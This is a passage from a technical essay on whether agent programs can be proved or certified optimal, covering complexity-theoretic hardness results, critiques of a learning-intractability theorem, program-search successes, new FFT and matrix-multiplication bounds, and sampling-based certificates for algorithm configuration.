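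This does not quite refute a finite version of Rice's theorem, because the method only has to be right about two special kinds of circuit. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) studies properties that every circuit either has or lacks. Its Black-Box Hypothesis is that if a fast algorithm can decide such a property from the circuit's code, another can decide it given only a limit on the circuit's size and the ability to run the circuit. The hypothesis implies P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could determine from the code whether a circuit ever outputs "yes", which no fast algorithm can do just by running it.

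Impagliazzo and colleagues then asked what would follow if the hypothesis were false. A natural counterexample would be a property that can change when a function's output changes on one input, for many choices of that input. We would usually miss the change if we only ran the circuit. But if we could detect it from the code, we could test whether another circuit ever outputs "yes" by reversing the function's output wherever that circuit outputs "yes" and checking whether the property changed.

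They proved that a sufficiently sensitive counterexample would yield subexponential-size circuits for this satisfiability problem, and polynomial-size circuits if the property depends only on the number of "yes" outputs. They conjectured that the hypothesis fails exactly when circuit satisfiability is easy. The October algorithms for 3-SAT do not make circuit satisfiability easy, because translating a circuit into a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for nearly every gate.

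These results concern arbitrary circuits that come with no explanation. A designer who built a circuit for a known reason can supply that reason as evidence, so the inspector does not have to work it out from the circuit itself.

### What would a proof either way change?

Finiteness leaves the hardness claims resting on these assumptions:

| Problem | Proved | Intractable if |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a program with $b$ bits of memory ever makes a mistake in an endless run | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE, which follows from P ≠ NP |
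| Smallest equivalent formula | Complete for the second level of the hierarchy | P ≠ NP |
| Smallest circuit for a table with blanks | NP-hard under randomised reductions | NP-complete problems have no fast randomised algorithms |
| Smallest circuit for a complete table | In NP | One-way functions exist |
| Exact $K^t$ for typical strings | Mildly hard exactly when one-way functions exist | One-way functions exist |
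| Any nontrivial property of the number of "yes" outputs | As hard as deciding formulas with at most one solution | NP-complete problems have no fast randomised algorithms |

Specialists disagree about how soon the main assumption, P ≠ NP, will be settled. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity that he does not expect a proof in his lifetime, by a human or a machine. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he feels for the first time that a proof "is not far". The recent progress on the algebraic version supports some optimism, since Fortnow too had called it the year's most important result in complexity theory.

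If P equalled NP, formula minimisation would become tractable. A fast algorithm could check whether two formulas agree on every input, which would put the problem in NP, and another fast algorithm could then solve it. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) notes that one could also efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. A designer could therefore find a proof that a program is optimal whenever a reasonably short one existed. The PSPACE-complete question about endless runs could remain intractable.

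If P = NP, one-way functions would not exist, and most cryptography would become breakable in theory. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who cautions that it would not necessarily be broken in practice, because the algorithm might be too slow. An algorithm for finding agent programs might also be too slow to use in practice.

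A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-time method for minimising every formula, but minimising formulas of practical size might still be feasible. The recent proof of the algebraic version of P ≠ NP shows how small a superpolynomial bound can be at practical sizes. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic showed that computing the permanent, a certain sum of products from an $n \times n$ table, takes circuits of size at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$. This grows faster than any polynomial, but with the hidden constant set to 1, it is only about $n^{2.7}$ when $n$ is a million. The best known circuits have size around $2^n$, so the minimum size could be anywhere between these bounds.

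P ≠ NP would not prove that one-way functions exist. Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies hold unpublished results that break some deployed cryptography, though he is much less sure what they are. Breaking particular systems would not rule out one-way functions, since other candidates might survive. But if there were no one-way functions, then for any polynomial $p$, a fast randomised algorithm could compute $K^t$, the length of the shortest fast program that outputs a given string, for all but a fraction $1/p(n)$ of strings, at infinitely many lengths $n$. P could still differ from NP, so minimising formulas could be intractable in the worst case even if $K^t$ were easy to compute for almost every string at those lengths.

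## Does worst-case hardness apply to programs found by training and search?

Designers train or search for a program that does well on one kind of task. They rarely need a method that works in every environment, so a result about the hardest inputs may not apply to their task. A theorem published in 2024 is meant to show that such a result applies to training when the goal is human-like behaviour.

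### The AI-by-Learning theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, claimed to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition "is intrinsically computationally intractable". They concluded that any AI system built in the near future is at best a decoy. The paper shares authors with the work on whether evolution could have found good heuristics, but its argument concerns an engineer instead of evolution.

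The engineer, a fictional Dr. Ingenia, works under ideal conditions. She can draw accurate examples of situations paired with the way a person behaved in them, and she can use any learning method. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program $A$ of at most $K$ bits such that

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the examples come from, $B$ is the set of possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains the behaviours that would be human-like in situation $s$. Suppose there are ten behaviours, and in every situation two of them are human-like. Choosing at random succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat this by a margin $\epsilon(n)$. The margin may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. The engineer may also fail on most attempts, as long as her chance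 of success doesn't shrink faster than that either. Bounded optimality requires far more, so a proof that even this task is intractable would be a strong result.

The proof starts from a problem closely related to finding a small program that fits a set of examples, which Hirahara proved hard in 2022. The input is a length limit $k$ and a way of drawing pairs $(x, y)$, where $y$ is a single bit. The problem is to distinguish two cases: either some efficient program of at most $k$ bits always predicts $y$ correctly from $x$, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

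Suppose we had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We could run it on these pairs, with $K = k$, and test the returned program on fresh pairs. If a perfect program exists, the method will at least sometimes return a program that is right, say, 51 per cent of the time, and a few tens of thousands of pairs are enough to distinguish that from guessing. If no such program exists, nothing the method returns can pass the test. The method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem, so under standard assumptions no such method exists.

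### Whose behaviour does the engineer have to learn?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof is flawed because the meaning of $\mathcal{D}$ changes. The criticized paper introduces $\mathcal{D}$ as the distribution of human behaviour, but its proof lets $\mathcal{D}$ be any distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample from. A method that learned human behaviour might fail on the strange distributions in Hirahara's problem, in which case it could not be used to solve that problem.

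To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with an easy task, such as labelling images by whether their average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would also show that this task is intractable. It would likewise show that no tractable method can learn to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, even though neural networks have done so successfully since 2012.

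Van Rooij and colleagues emphasize the requirement that a polynomial-time program can generate the examples. This excludes some distributions, but Guerzhoy points out that it still allows examples in which $y$ comes from a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to scramble its input unpredictably. Nobody has shown that human behaviour contains such patterns. Similarly, satisfiability is hard in general, but formulas with at most two variables in each clause are easy, so being an instance of satisfiability doesn't make a formula hard.

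A defender might reply that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including ones that a learner could not recover from inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy doubts this, because working memory is small and people usually need pen and paper for long calculations. Learning may become much easier if the examples include the written steps, and if they include code for the algorithm, the learner may only have to find and reuse it. If the data leave all of this out, the difficulty comes from withholding information. Similarly, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a random secret key missing from the data, but this is not an interesting limit on learning.

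Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that their ideal conditions make the theorem a lower bound on the difficulty. If Dr. Ingenia fails with perfect data, real engineers with worse data must fail too. This doesn't follow, because her task is harder than theirs in one respect. She has to succeed on every distribution that a fast program can generate, while a real engineer needs to succeed on only one.

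Guerzhoy's other main objection concerns the omission of inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some answers over others. Convolutional neural networks, for example, look for the same patterns in every part of an image, which suits photographs. Guerzhoy does not count the omission as an error in the proof. The theorem covers biased methods too, and no bias helps with every distribution. Bias matters once the distribution is fixed, so the whole argument depends on substituting one distribution for another.

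Defining human behaviour precisely would not be enough to repair the hardness argument. If a good program exists for a single fixed distribution, some learning method has that program built in and returns it immediately. A hardness claim would have to concern a growing family of human-like distributions, or the difficulty of finding a learning method with the right bias. Finding the right bias is another design problem, and the proofs about evolution show only that such problems are hard in arbitrary environments.

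Guerzhoy's article appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. In separate work, van Rooij and Guest again rely on the theorem and describe AI systems as decoys that cannot scale to human cognition.

According to Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the proof establishes that, under standard assumptions, some functions are easy to compute but cannot be learned from examples by any efficient method, which theorists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy also questions whether sceptics can safely assume P ≠ NP. Evolution produced organisms with human-level language. If producing them is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place, and Guerzhoy finds it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP. But here too, evolution may not have faced a hard case. Guerzhoy accepts that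 nobody has proved that learning human behaviour from data is tractable, either.

### What program search has found

Whether the tasks people care about are hard cases is partly an empirical question. In 1987 Alexia Massalin built a "superoptimiser", which tried every short sequence of machine instructions, starting with the shortest. It found a four-instruction program that determines whether a number is negative, zero or positive, without the conditional jumps a programmer would normally use. The search had already rejected every shorter sequence, so it also certified that no shorter program was possible with the instructions it considered. It could reject a sequence after a single failed test. But with 100 possible instructions at each position, there are 100 million sequences of length four and $10^{24}$ of length twelve.

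In 2013 Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken gave up this certificate to search for longer programs. Their system, STOKE, made random changes to a sequence of instructions. It usually kept changes that made the sequence faster or improved its results on test inputs, but sometimes kept worse ones to avoid getting stuck. For one cryptographic routine, it found code 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than a standard compiler's output.

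Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to programs and an automatic test to score the results. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49.

Newer systems can combine such a search with a proof of correctness. FizzBuzz is a children's counting game that replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz", and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". Programmers have competed since 2020 to print the sequence as fast as possible. An early winner reached 65 gigabytes per second, and a 2024 program reached 224. *FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote 1,053 lines of machine-level code that printed 334 gigabytes per second on its slowest run, faster than the best human program on the same machine. A theorem in Lean guarantees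 that every byte of the output is correct on up to 64 processor threads, but the theorem does not show that the program is the fastest possible.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a larger comparison, records 153 runs in which 18 AI models worked on their own to improve a program that trains a small language model. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, closed 81.7 per cent of the gap between the starting program and the human record in 8.7 days. After one day it had closed about 41 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models had the same task, so most of the difference probably comes from how likely each was to suggest useful changes. Without the human record, these runs would not show how much better a program could be.

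Mathematics gives stronger evidence that worst-case hardness need not stop a search. Finding a formal proof of limited length is NP-hard in general, but on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 papers of new results that one of its internal models had produced. Many of them solved problems that specialists had been unable to solve for decades.

The same release also contains new worst-case barriers, which apply to a program however its designer found it. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists one for Vertex Cover, which in a social network means picking the fewest users so that every friendship includes at least one of them. A simple method repeatedly takes a friendship that is not yet covered and picks both users. Any solution must include at least one of the two, so this method never picks more than twice as many users as necessary. The new theorem shows that guaranteeing any fixed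 factor below two is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no amount of training will produce a fast program with such a guarantee for all networks, but a trained program might still come very close to the minimum on real networks.

### The fast Fourier transform

Long use is not good evidence that a program is optimal. This is true even of the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which runs in medical scanners, audio software and mobile phones and has had more users than almost any other program.

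The Fourier transform takes $N$ measurements of a signal, such as a sound, and calculates how much of each of $N$ frequencies it contains. Calculating each frequency separately takes about $N^2$ operations. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits the measurements into those with even and odd positions, transforms each half by the same method, and combines the results with about $N$ more operations. Since a list of length $N$ can be halved $\log_2 N$ times, the total is about $N \log_2 N$. For a million measurements, that is about 20 million operations instead of a trillion.

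For six decades, improvements to the fast Fourier transform changed only the constant in front of $N \log N$. *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms from Matrix Non-rigidity*, by Alman and Rao, lowered that constant from 5, in Cooley and Tukey's version, to 3.75. It also saved one operation in 24 on the Walsh-Hadamard transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that needs only additions and subtractions. This was apparently the first improvement on the simple method for that transform.

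OpenAI's October release included an algorithm for the Fourier transform that lowers the exponent on the logarithm in the running time. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the new running time as $n \log^{0.9999999999999} n$, "give or take some 9's". If the constant factor stayed the same, that exponent would save far less than one operation on a million measurements. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, describes the FFT as no longer the fastest method "in some VERY theoretical sense". Aaronson expects no direct practical use, but thinks that people who understood the ideas behind the October results could apply some of them in practice.

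The same release broke a similar barrier for multiplying whole numbers. Fast multiplication treats the digits of each number as a signal, takes the Fourier transforms of both, multiplies them frequency by frequency, and transforms the result back. In 2021, Harvey and van der Hoeven's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* proved that numbers with $n$ bits can be multiplied in about $n \log n$ steps, as Schönhage and Strassen had conjectured fifty years earlier. Specialists widely believed this was the best possible, according to Harvey (2026), *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*. The October algorithm reduces the number of steps by a factor of $(\log n)^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-182}$. Even ignoring constants, $\log n$ would have to be $2^{2^{182}}$ to halve the number of steps.

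Harvey nevertheless calls this a huge improvement. The best advance in the previous half-century, by Martin Fürer in 2007, saved less than a factor of $\log \log n$, which any fixed power of $\log n$ eventually far exceeds. The new algorithm's record was soon broken. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such bounds, lists a separate result as the latest for multiplication, and Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, says the October method is already not optimal. He adds that most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms have constants too large for the algorithms to be useful at any practical size.

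### What a lower bound certifies

To show that the FFT could not be beaten, someone would have had to prove a lower bound, a minimum number of operations that every possible method must use. Such a proof needs an exact definition of a method. The linear-circuit model defines a method as a circuit in which each gate multiplies each of two available values by a constant and adds the results. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and the FFT uses about $N \log_2 N$.

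Jacques Morgenstern proved a lower bound in 1973 for circuits in which no constant is larger than 1 in absolute value. The proof follows a determinant, a number that measures how much a linear calculation stretches volumes. Consider the largest determinant we can form from any $N$ of the values computed so far. At the start it is 1. Each gate can at most double it, because the gate adds two earlier values without enlarging either. The determinant of the Fourier transform is $N^{N/2}$ in absolute value, so the number of gates must be at least

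$$\log_2 N^{N/2} = \frac{N}{2} \log_2 N$$

Within this model, the FFT is therefore at most twice as large as the smallest circuit. The proof fails if constants can be large, because a gate that multiplies both values by 1,000 could increase the determinant 2,000-fold. Without a restriction like this, nobody had proved that any explicitly described linear calculation needs more than a fixed multiple of $N$ gates.

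On 24 November 2026, OpenAI settled the question for circuits with arbitrary constants. As Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, it proved that every circuit for the Fourier transform needs at least a constant times $N\sqrt{\log N}$ gates, and that $N (\log N)^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ gates are enough for any $\varepsilon > 0$. The FFT, which uses on the order of $N \log N$ gates, therefore uses more than necessary. By Morgenstern's argument, circuits this small must use constants that grow without limit as $N$ grows.

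The construction first writes the Walsh-Hadamard transform as a product of many simple operations that can be done in any order. When a circuit processes many signals together, a polynomial gives almost all of the results exactly, and its degree grows only like the square root of the number of operations. The few exceptions are in known positions, so the circuit can correct them. For the lower bound, OpenAI showed that any much smaller circuit would give a matrix determined by a few of its rows, except for a small number of entries. The structure of the Fourier transform rules this out.

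This is a certificate in the sense needed for bounded optimality, because it covers every rival circuit without examining them one by one. No search, by a person or a machine, will therefore find linear circuits for the Fourier transform whose size grows more slowly than $N\sqrt{\log N}$. The certificate also takes little compute to check. Within a day, a blogger had rebuilt the Lean proof in about four hours on an Apple M1 Max.

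The certificate covers only what the model counts. The model ignores the time needed to move data between memory and processor, which dominates in practice, and the rounding errors that very large constants can cause. Ignoring constants, Maier estimates that even an ideal implementation would save at most a factor of four or five for a million measurements, since $\log N$ is about 20 and its square root about 4.5. A designer who wants the fastest transform on a particular chip still has to search for it. SPIRAL, a long-running Carnegie Mellon University project described in LambdaClass' *Verified Code Optimization in Lean 4*, automatically generates highly optimised code for such transforms, but the November theorem cannot show whether any of that code is the best for its chip.

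Although specialists underestimated what algorithms could do for multiplying whole numbers, many of them overestimated it for multiplying tables of numbers. Multiplying two $n \times n$ tables takes about $n^3$ operations by the school method, and Strassen showed in 1969 that a smaller power of $n$ is enough. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a long-standing conjecture that the exponent could be brought down almost to 2, so that multiplying two tables would take barely longer than writing them down. Aaronson recalls colleagues expressing extreme confidence in this. OpenAI found a method with exponent 9/4 in October and proved in November that no method has a lower one.

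Even an exact exponent may not identify the best program of a given size. Repeatedly applying a method that multiplies 4 × 4 tables with $r$ multiplications to larger tables gives an exponent of $\log_4 r$. AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications give an exponent of about 2.79. Since the exponent cannot be below 9/4, $r$ must be at least $4^{9/4}$, or about 22.6. The theorem shows that multiplying 4 × 4 tables this way takes at least 23 multiplications, but not whether 48 is the fewest possible.

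## Can near-optimal performance be certified instead?

Agent designers can rarely prove that a program is the best, but a weaker guarantee is often enough. They can show that the program's value reaches a target, that it is nearly as good as the best in a list of candidates, or that no program could do much better. These claims are easier to check than optimality, but they depend on assumptions about how the designer tests the program and where it will run.

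### Does the program reach a target value?

Calculating a program's exact value can be hard even when the program is short. Littman and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to build a sand castle and can either dig a moat or build. Digging produces a moat half the time. Building succeeds half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't. The plan "dig, dig, build" has a moat by its last step with probability 3/4, so it succeeds with probability

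$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.4375$$

Two on-off variables describe this beach, so it has only four states. A problem with 100 such variables could have about 10<sup>30</sup>. Littman and colleagues proved that for problems described this compactly, deciding whether a plan's chance of success exceeds a threshold is PP-complete for plans without loops and PSPACE-complete for plans with loops.

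Simulating the plan is easy, however, because a computer can draw each new state from the same description, one variable at a time. A designer can therefore run the program many times and take the average score. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. If the episodes are independent and each score lies between 0 and 1, the average of $m$ scores differs from the true value by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. To keep this probability below $\delta$, the designer needs

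$$m = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. About 38,000 episodes are enough to estimate the value to within 0.01 with 99.9 per cent confidence, however many states the environment has and however long the program is. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many episodes, but reducing the chance of a mistake tenfold takes only about 11,500 more.

This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because the exact answer can depend on a single rare outcome that sampling would almost certainly miss. Sampling leaves such close cases undecided. For example, the designer can claim a value of at least 0.80 if the sample average is at least 0.81, but can't tell from an average of 0.805 whether the value is at least 0.80.

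Hoeffding's inequality also gives a looser bound than necessary for programs that almost always succeed. If a program succeeds 688 times in a row, the designer can claim with 99.9 per cent confidence that its success rate is at least 99 per cent, because a program with a lower rate would have less than one chance in a thousand of such a run.

The episodes must be independent, though. Suppose a chess program plays its 38,000 games over 380 evenings, with one opponent per evening for 100 games. If the opponent largely determines the result, the designer has only about 380 independent observations, and the error could be 0.1 instead of 0.01. Scores are also not independent when an agent learns, because its later scores depend on its earlier experience. The designer then has to restart the agent for every episode and count its whole learning period as one observation.

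The test episodes must also come from the environments that the agent will face. If 5 per cent of its work after installation is of a kind missing from the tests, its value can fall by up to 0.05, and testing it on more episodes of the same kinds would not reveal this.

### Is it nearly the best of a list?

Suppose a designer tests 1,000 programs on 100 episodes each and picks the one with the highest success rate. If every program has a true success rate of 50 per cent, the winner will typically succeed in about 66 episodes by luck. The designer therefore can't treat the winner's observed success rate like the result of testing a single program chosen in advance.

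The union bound solves this problem. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the total chance of error at one in a thousand, the designer allows each of the 1,000 estimates a chance of one in a million. With $n$ candidates, each needs

$$m = \frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, or about 72,500 in this case. This is less than twice as many as for a single program, although testing all 1,000 takes 72.5 million runs.

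The program with the highest average is then at most 0.02 worse than the best on the list. In general, the shortfall is at most $2\varepsilon$, because the designer may overrate one program and underrate another by up to $\varepsilon$ each, as in Russell and Subramanian's learning theorem.

In *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, Gupta and Roughgarden (2015) extended this reasoning to infinite families of algorithms. A designer samples problems from an unknown distribution and picks the algorithm that does best on the sample. The number of problems needed depends on the family's pseudo-dimension, which measures how many different patterns of scores its algorithms can produce. They proved that the pseudo-dimension is small for many families of simple heuristics.

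For example, we can fill a rucksack by packing items in decreasing order of value/weight^ρ. With ρ = 0 the most valuable items go first, and with ρ = 1 those with the most value per kilogram go first. There are infinitely many choices of ρ, but any two items of different weights change places at only one ρ. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, so the family produces at most 4,951 different orders, and only finitely many across any finite sample of problems.

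Gupta and Roughgarden apply their results to an auction in which the US government bought back broadcasting licences from television stations, expecting to resell them for more than $20 billion. The auction used a simple rule that favoured valuable stations and penalised those that interfered with many others. Its designers chose how to combine the two criteria by trial and error on artificial examples. The theory supports this method for families of simple rules, provided the artificial examples resemble the real auction.

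As with agnostic learning, these results bound the number of examples needed but not the computation. All the candidates can share the same test problems, so by the formula above, about 230 billion episodes would be enough to estimate the value of every program that fits in 8 megabytes to within 0.01. But the designer would still have to run all $2^{2^{26}}$ programs on those episodes.

The designer also needs a stable distribution. Gupta and Roughgarden showed that if an adversary chooses the problems one at a time, no learner can be sure of eventually doing almost as well on average as the best member of certain natural families of algorithms. The adversary can exploit the fact that a tiny change in an algorithm's settings can greatly change the result. They obtained positive results for problems that include some random variation. Regret bounds against efficient policies similarly limit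 how far an agent's total reward falls below that of the best policy in a class with bounded computation.

### Candidates with very different running times

Many programs for hard problems have adjustable settings. CPLEX, a widely used optimisation package, has 135. Algorithm configuration is the automatic choice of such settings. It is a small version of the bounded designer's problem, because the aim is to find a program that does well on a particular distribution of problems when time matters.

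Sampling can fail completely when the aim is to minimise average running time. *LeapsAndBounds* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2018) describes a program that takes $b$ seconds with probability $1/b$ and no time otherwise, so its average is one second for any $b$. If $b$ is a million, 38,000 test runs have a 96 per cent chance of missing the slow case, in which case the program appears to take no time. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply because the running time has no upper limit.

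Kleinberg, Leyton-Brown and Lucier (2017), in *Efficiency Through Procrastination*, avoided this by letting the designer ignore a small proportion of slow runs. They call a configuration $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-optimal if there is a time limit that satisfies two conditions. At most a fraction $\delta$ of the configuration's runs exceed the limit, and its average running time, with runs cut off at the limit, is at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times the lowest average running time of any configuration.

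This can allow a poor choice if $\delta$ is large. In one of their examples, a configuration solves every problem in 10 milliseconds. Another takes 5 milliseconds on 80 per cent of problems, 100 on 10 per cent and 1,000 on the remaining 10 per cent. Its average is 114 milliseconds, but it counts as optimal if the designer ignores the slowest 20 per cent of runs.

Their method, Structured Procrastination, keeps a queue of test problems for each configuration. It always works on the configuration with the lowest average runtime so far, counting an unfinished run as if it had ended at its time limit. If a run doesn't finish, the method doubles the time limit for that problem and moves it to the back of the queue, so it spends a long time on one problem only after looking for easier ones. Many earlier methods set their time limits by the best candidate so far, so they could lose a lot of time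 if they started with a slow one.

With $n$ configurations, of which the best takes $T$ seconds on average, the method needs at most about

$$\frac{n\,T}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

seconds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no method can do much better in the worst case. Every configuration might be the best, so a method has to try all $n$. It takes about $1/\delta$ runs to see one slow run, and about $1/\varepsilon^2$ slow runs to estimate how common they are. With 1,000 configurations, a best average of one second, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives 10 million seconds, or 116 days.

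When there are too many configurations to try, a configuration procedure can draw some at random and compare the result with the best configuration outside the top fraction $\gamma$. A random sample of 688 configurations includes one from the top 1 per cent with probability 99.9 per cent. This guarantee is useful only if the best configurations in the family perform well, and in a family of random 8-megabyte strings, for example, the top 1 per cent would not play legal chess.

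Weisz and colleagues simplified the method with LeapsAndBounds, which starts with an estimate of the best average running time and uses it to set a total time budget for each configuration. If no configuration finishes its test problems within the budget, the algorithm raises the estimate and tries again. In a test on 972 configurations of a satisfiability solver, LeapsAndBounds and Structured Procrastination chose the same configuration, but LeapsAndBounds took 933.5 days of processor time and Structured Procrastination took 1,850. The guarantee was still loose because it allowed an average running time 20 per cent above the best after ignoring up to a fifth of the runs.

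LeapsAndBounds can finish sooner when running times vary little, but unlike Structured Procrastination, it does not provide a steadily improving guarantee that the designer can accept at any time. *Procrastinating with Confidence* (2019) presented a method meant to combine both advantages.

### Measuring utility instead of running time

Most people do not value time in proportion to its length. An answer that takes two days and one that takes 200 are equally useless to someone who needs a new schedule every day. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2023) therefore gives each run a utility that falls from 1 to 0 as its running time increases. This is closer to Russell and Subramanian's definition of value, and it makes sampling reliable again because very slow runs can no longer dominate the average.

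It also limits how much utility the designer can miss by stopping a run early. Suppose an answer after one minute is worth at most 0.4. Configuration A finishes 95 per cent of its runs within a minute, and these contribute 0.70 to its average utility. The other 5 per cent can add at most 0.02, so its value is between 0.70 and 0.72. Configuration B finishes 60 per cent, which contribute 0.55. The other 40 per cent can add at most 0.16, so its value is between 0.55 and 0.71. Since A is worth at least 0.70 and B at most 0.71, A is at most 0.01 worse than B.

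Graham and colleagues present this as an exchange between a prover and a sceptic who sees running times only up to each limit. The sceptic should accept A as nearly the best exactly when A's lowest possible value is at most $\varepsilon$ below every rival's highest. Otherwise, the unseen running times could make a rival more than $\varepsilon$ better. In practice, the designer must also allow for sampling error. Graham and colleagues' method, Utilitarian Procrastination, gradually reduces both this error and the error from unseen running times. It needs at most a logarithmic factor more samples than the minimum.

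That method keeps running a poor candidate until it can rule the candidate out. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration for Infinite Parameter Spaces* (Graham and Leyton-Brown, 2024) instead proposes always running the candidate with the highest upper bound. Once a poor candidate's upper bound falls below the others, further runs go to the better candidates. On a fixed list of candidates, this was often ten times faster. The paper's full method, COUP, also keeps drawing new candidates, so its guarantee gradually covers a larger part of an infinite family.

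*Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared an improved COUP with SMAC, a popular method that provides no guarantees. The comparison used four satisfiability solvers on 20 sets of problems, with four days for each of the 80 combinations. The two methods' results were within 10 per cent of each other in 71 cases. Of the other nine, SMAC did better in five and COUP in four. A designer could therefore usually get a guarantee without accepting a worse program.

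Proving a tight guarantee took longer than finding a good configuration. Every solver had at least one set of problems on which COUP could not prove a small $\varepsilon$ in the time available. How much slowdown a given $\varepsilon$ allows depends on the utility function. In these experiments, each doubling of the running time between a millisecond and an hour lowered utility by about 0.046, so a configuration within 0.05 of the best could take roughly twice as long on every problem. Asymptotic bounded optimality instead defines its allowance directly in terms of machine speed.

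COUP uses a learned model to suggest half of its new candidates and draws the other half at random. The random half preserves the guarantee about the top fraction of the family, but COUP must draw twice as many candidates. Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that the suggestions can come from any model. A designer can therefore use a powerful but unexplained search method and still certify the result against the random candidates.

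The certificate holds only for the chosen utility function. Graham and colleagues examined the solvers in a 2023 competition with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. The winner beat only two of its rivals under every possible utility function. If the limit had been below about 1,000 seconds, the fourth-place solver would usually have won under the same scoring rule.

### How far is the program from the unknown optimum?

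So far the designer has compared a program only with others in the same family. To cover programs that nobody has thought of, the designer needs an upper bound on what any program could achieve. A perfectly rational agent with unlimited computation does at least as well as the best program on a real machine. If such an agent's value is at most $B$, then

$$V(l_{\mathrm{opt}}, M, \mathbf{E}) - V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) \leq B - V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

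The right-hand side is a gap certificate. It requires only an upper bound on the unlimited agent's performance and a lower bound on the given program's performance, without a search through the rival programs. Hutter's "valid approximations" provide only the lower bound.

The simplest upper bound is the highest possible score. If utility cannot exceed 1 and COUP has shown that a configuration has a utility of at least 0.70, no program can beat it by more than 0.30. Graham and colleagues call this gap the utility "still on the table" and divide it into two parts. If the highest upper bound among the configurations considered so far is 0.78, testing them further can raise the guaranteed utility by at most 0.08. The other 0.22 could come only from new configurations. COUP uses this comparison to help decide when to draw more.

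A better bound takes the environment into account. *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) describes an agent, Mary, who predicts a series of yes-or-no outcomes and earns 1 point for each correct prediction. Suppose the outcomes are so noisy that even someone who knew their exact probabilities would be right only 80 per cent of the time. If Mary's program is right 78 per cent of the time, its average score per prediction is within 0.02 of the best possible program's. A designer who knows only that no program can score above 100 per cent can certify only that the gap is at most 0.22.

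We can often find an upper bound on an agent's performance by calculating how well it would do if it knew all the hidden information. The robot described earlier can run a few tests before it digs for gold, silver or copper. If it knew what was at every site, it would earn about 2.59 on average, assuming that the sites are independent. Its best policy earns about 2.28, so no other policy can earn more than 0.31 extra. A designer who found this policy by guesswork could therefore certify it as nearly optimal without solving the NP-hard problem of choosing the tests.

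The same approach is almost useless for the robot at the edge of a gap. If the robot knew whether the gap was a staircase, a hole or a canyon, it would earn 1 on average. With time for two checks, its best policy earns 5/12. The certificate therefore shows only that this policy is within 7/12 of optimal, although it is already optimal. The 7/12 comes entirely from the robot's lack of information, which no program can remove.

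The sand castle example shows how to tighten such a bound. An agent with unlimited time succeeds eventually, so $B = 1$, and the certified gap for "dig, dig, build" is 0.5625. If we keep the limit of three steps but let the agent choose each action after seeing the state, its best chance of success is 0.578, which we can calculate by working backwards through four states and three steps. The gap then falls to about 0.14. The bound of 0.578 is exact because the fixed plan "build, build, build" achieves it.

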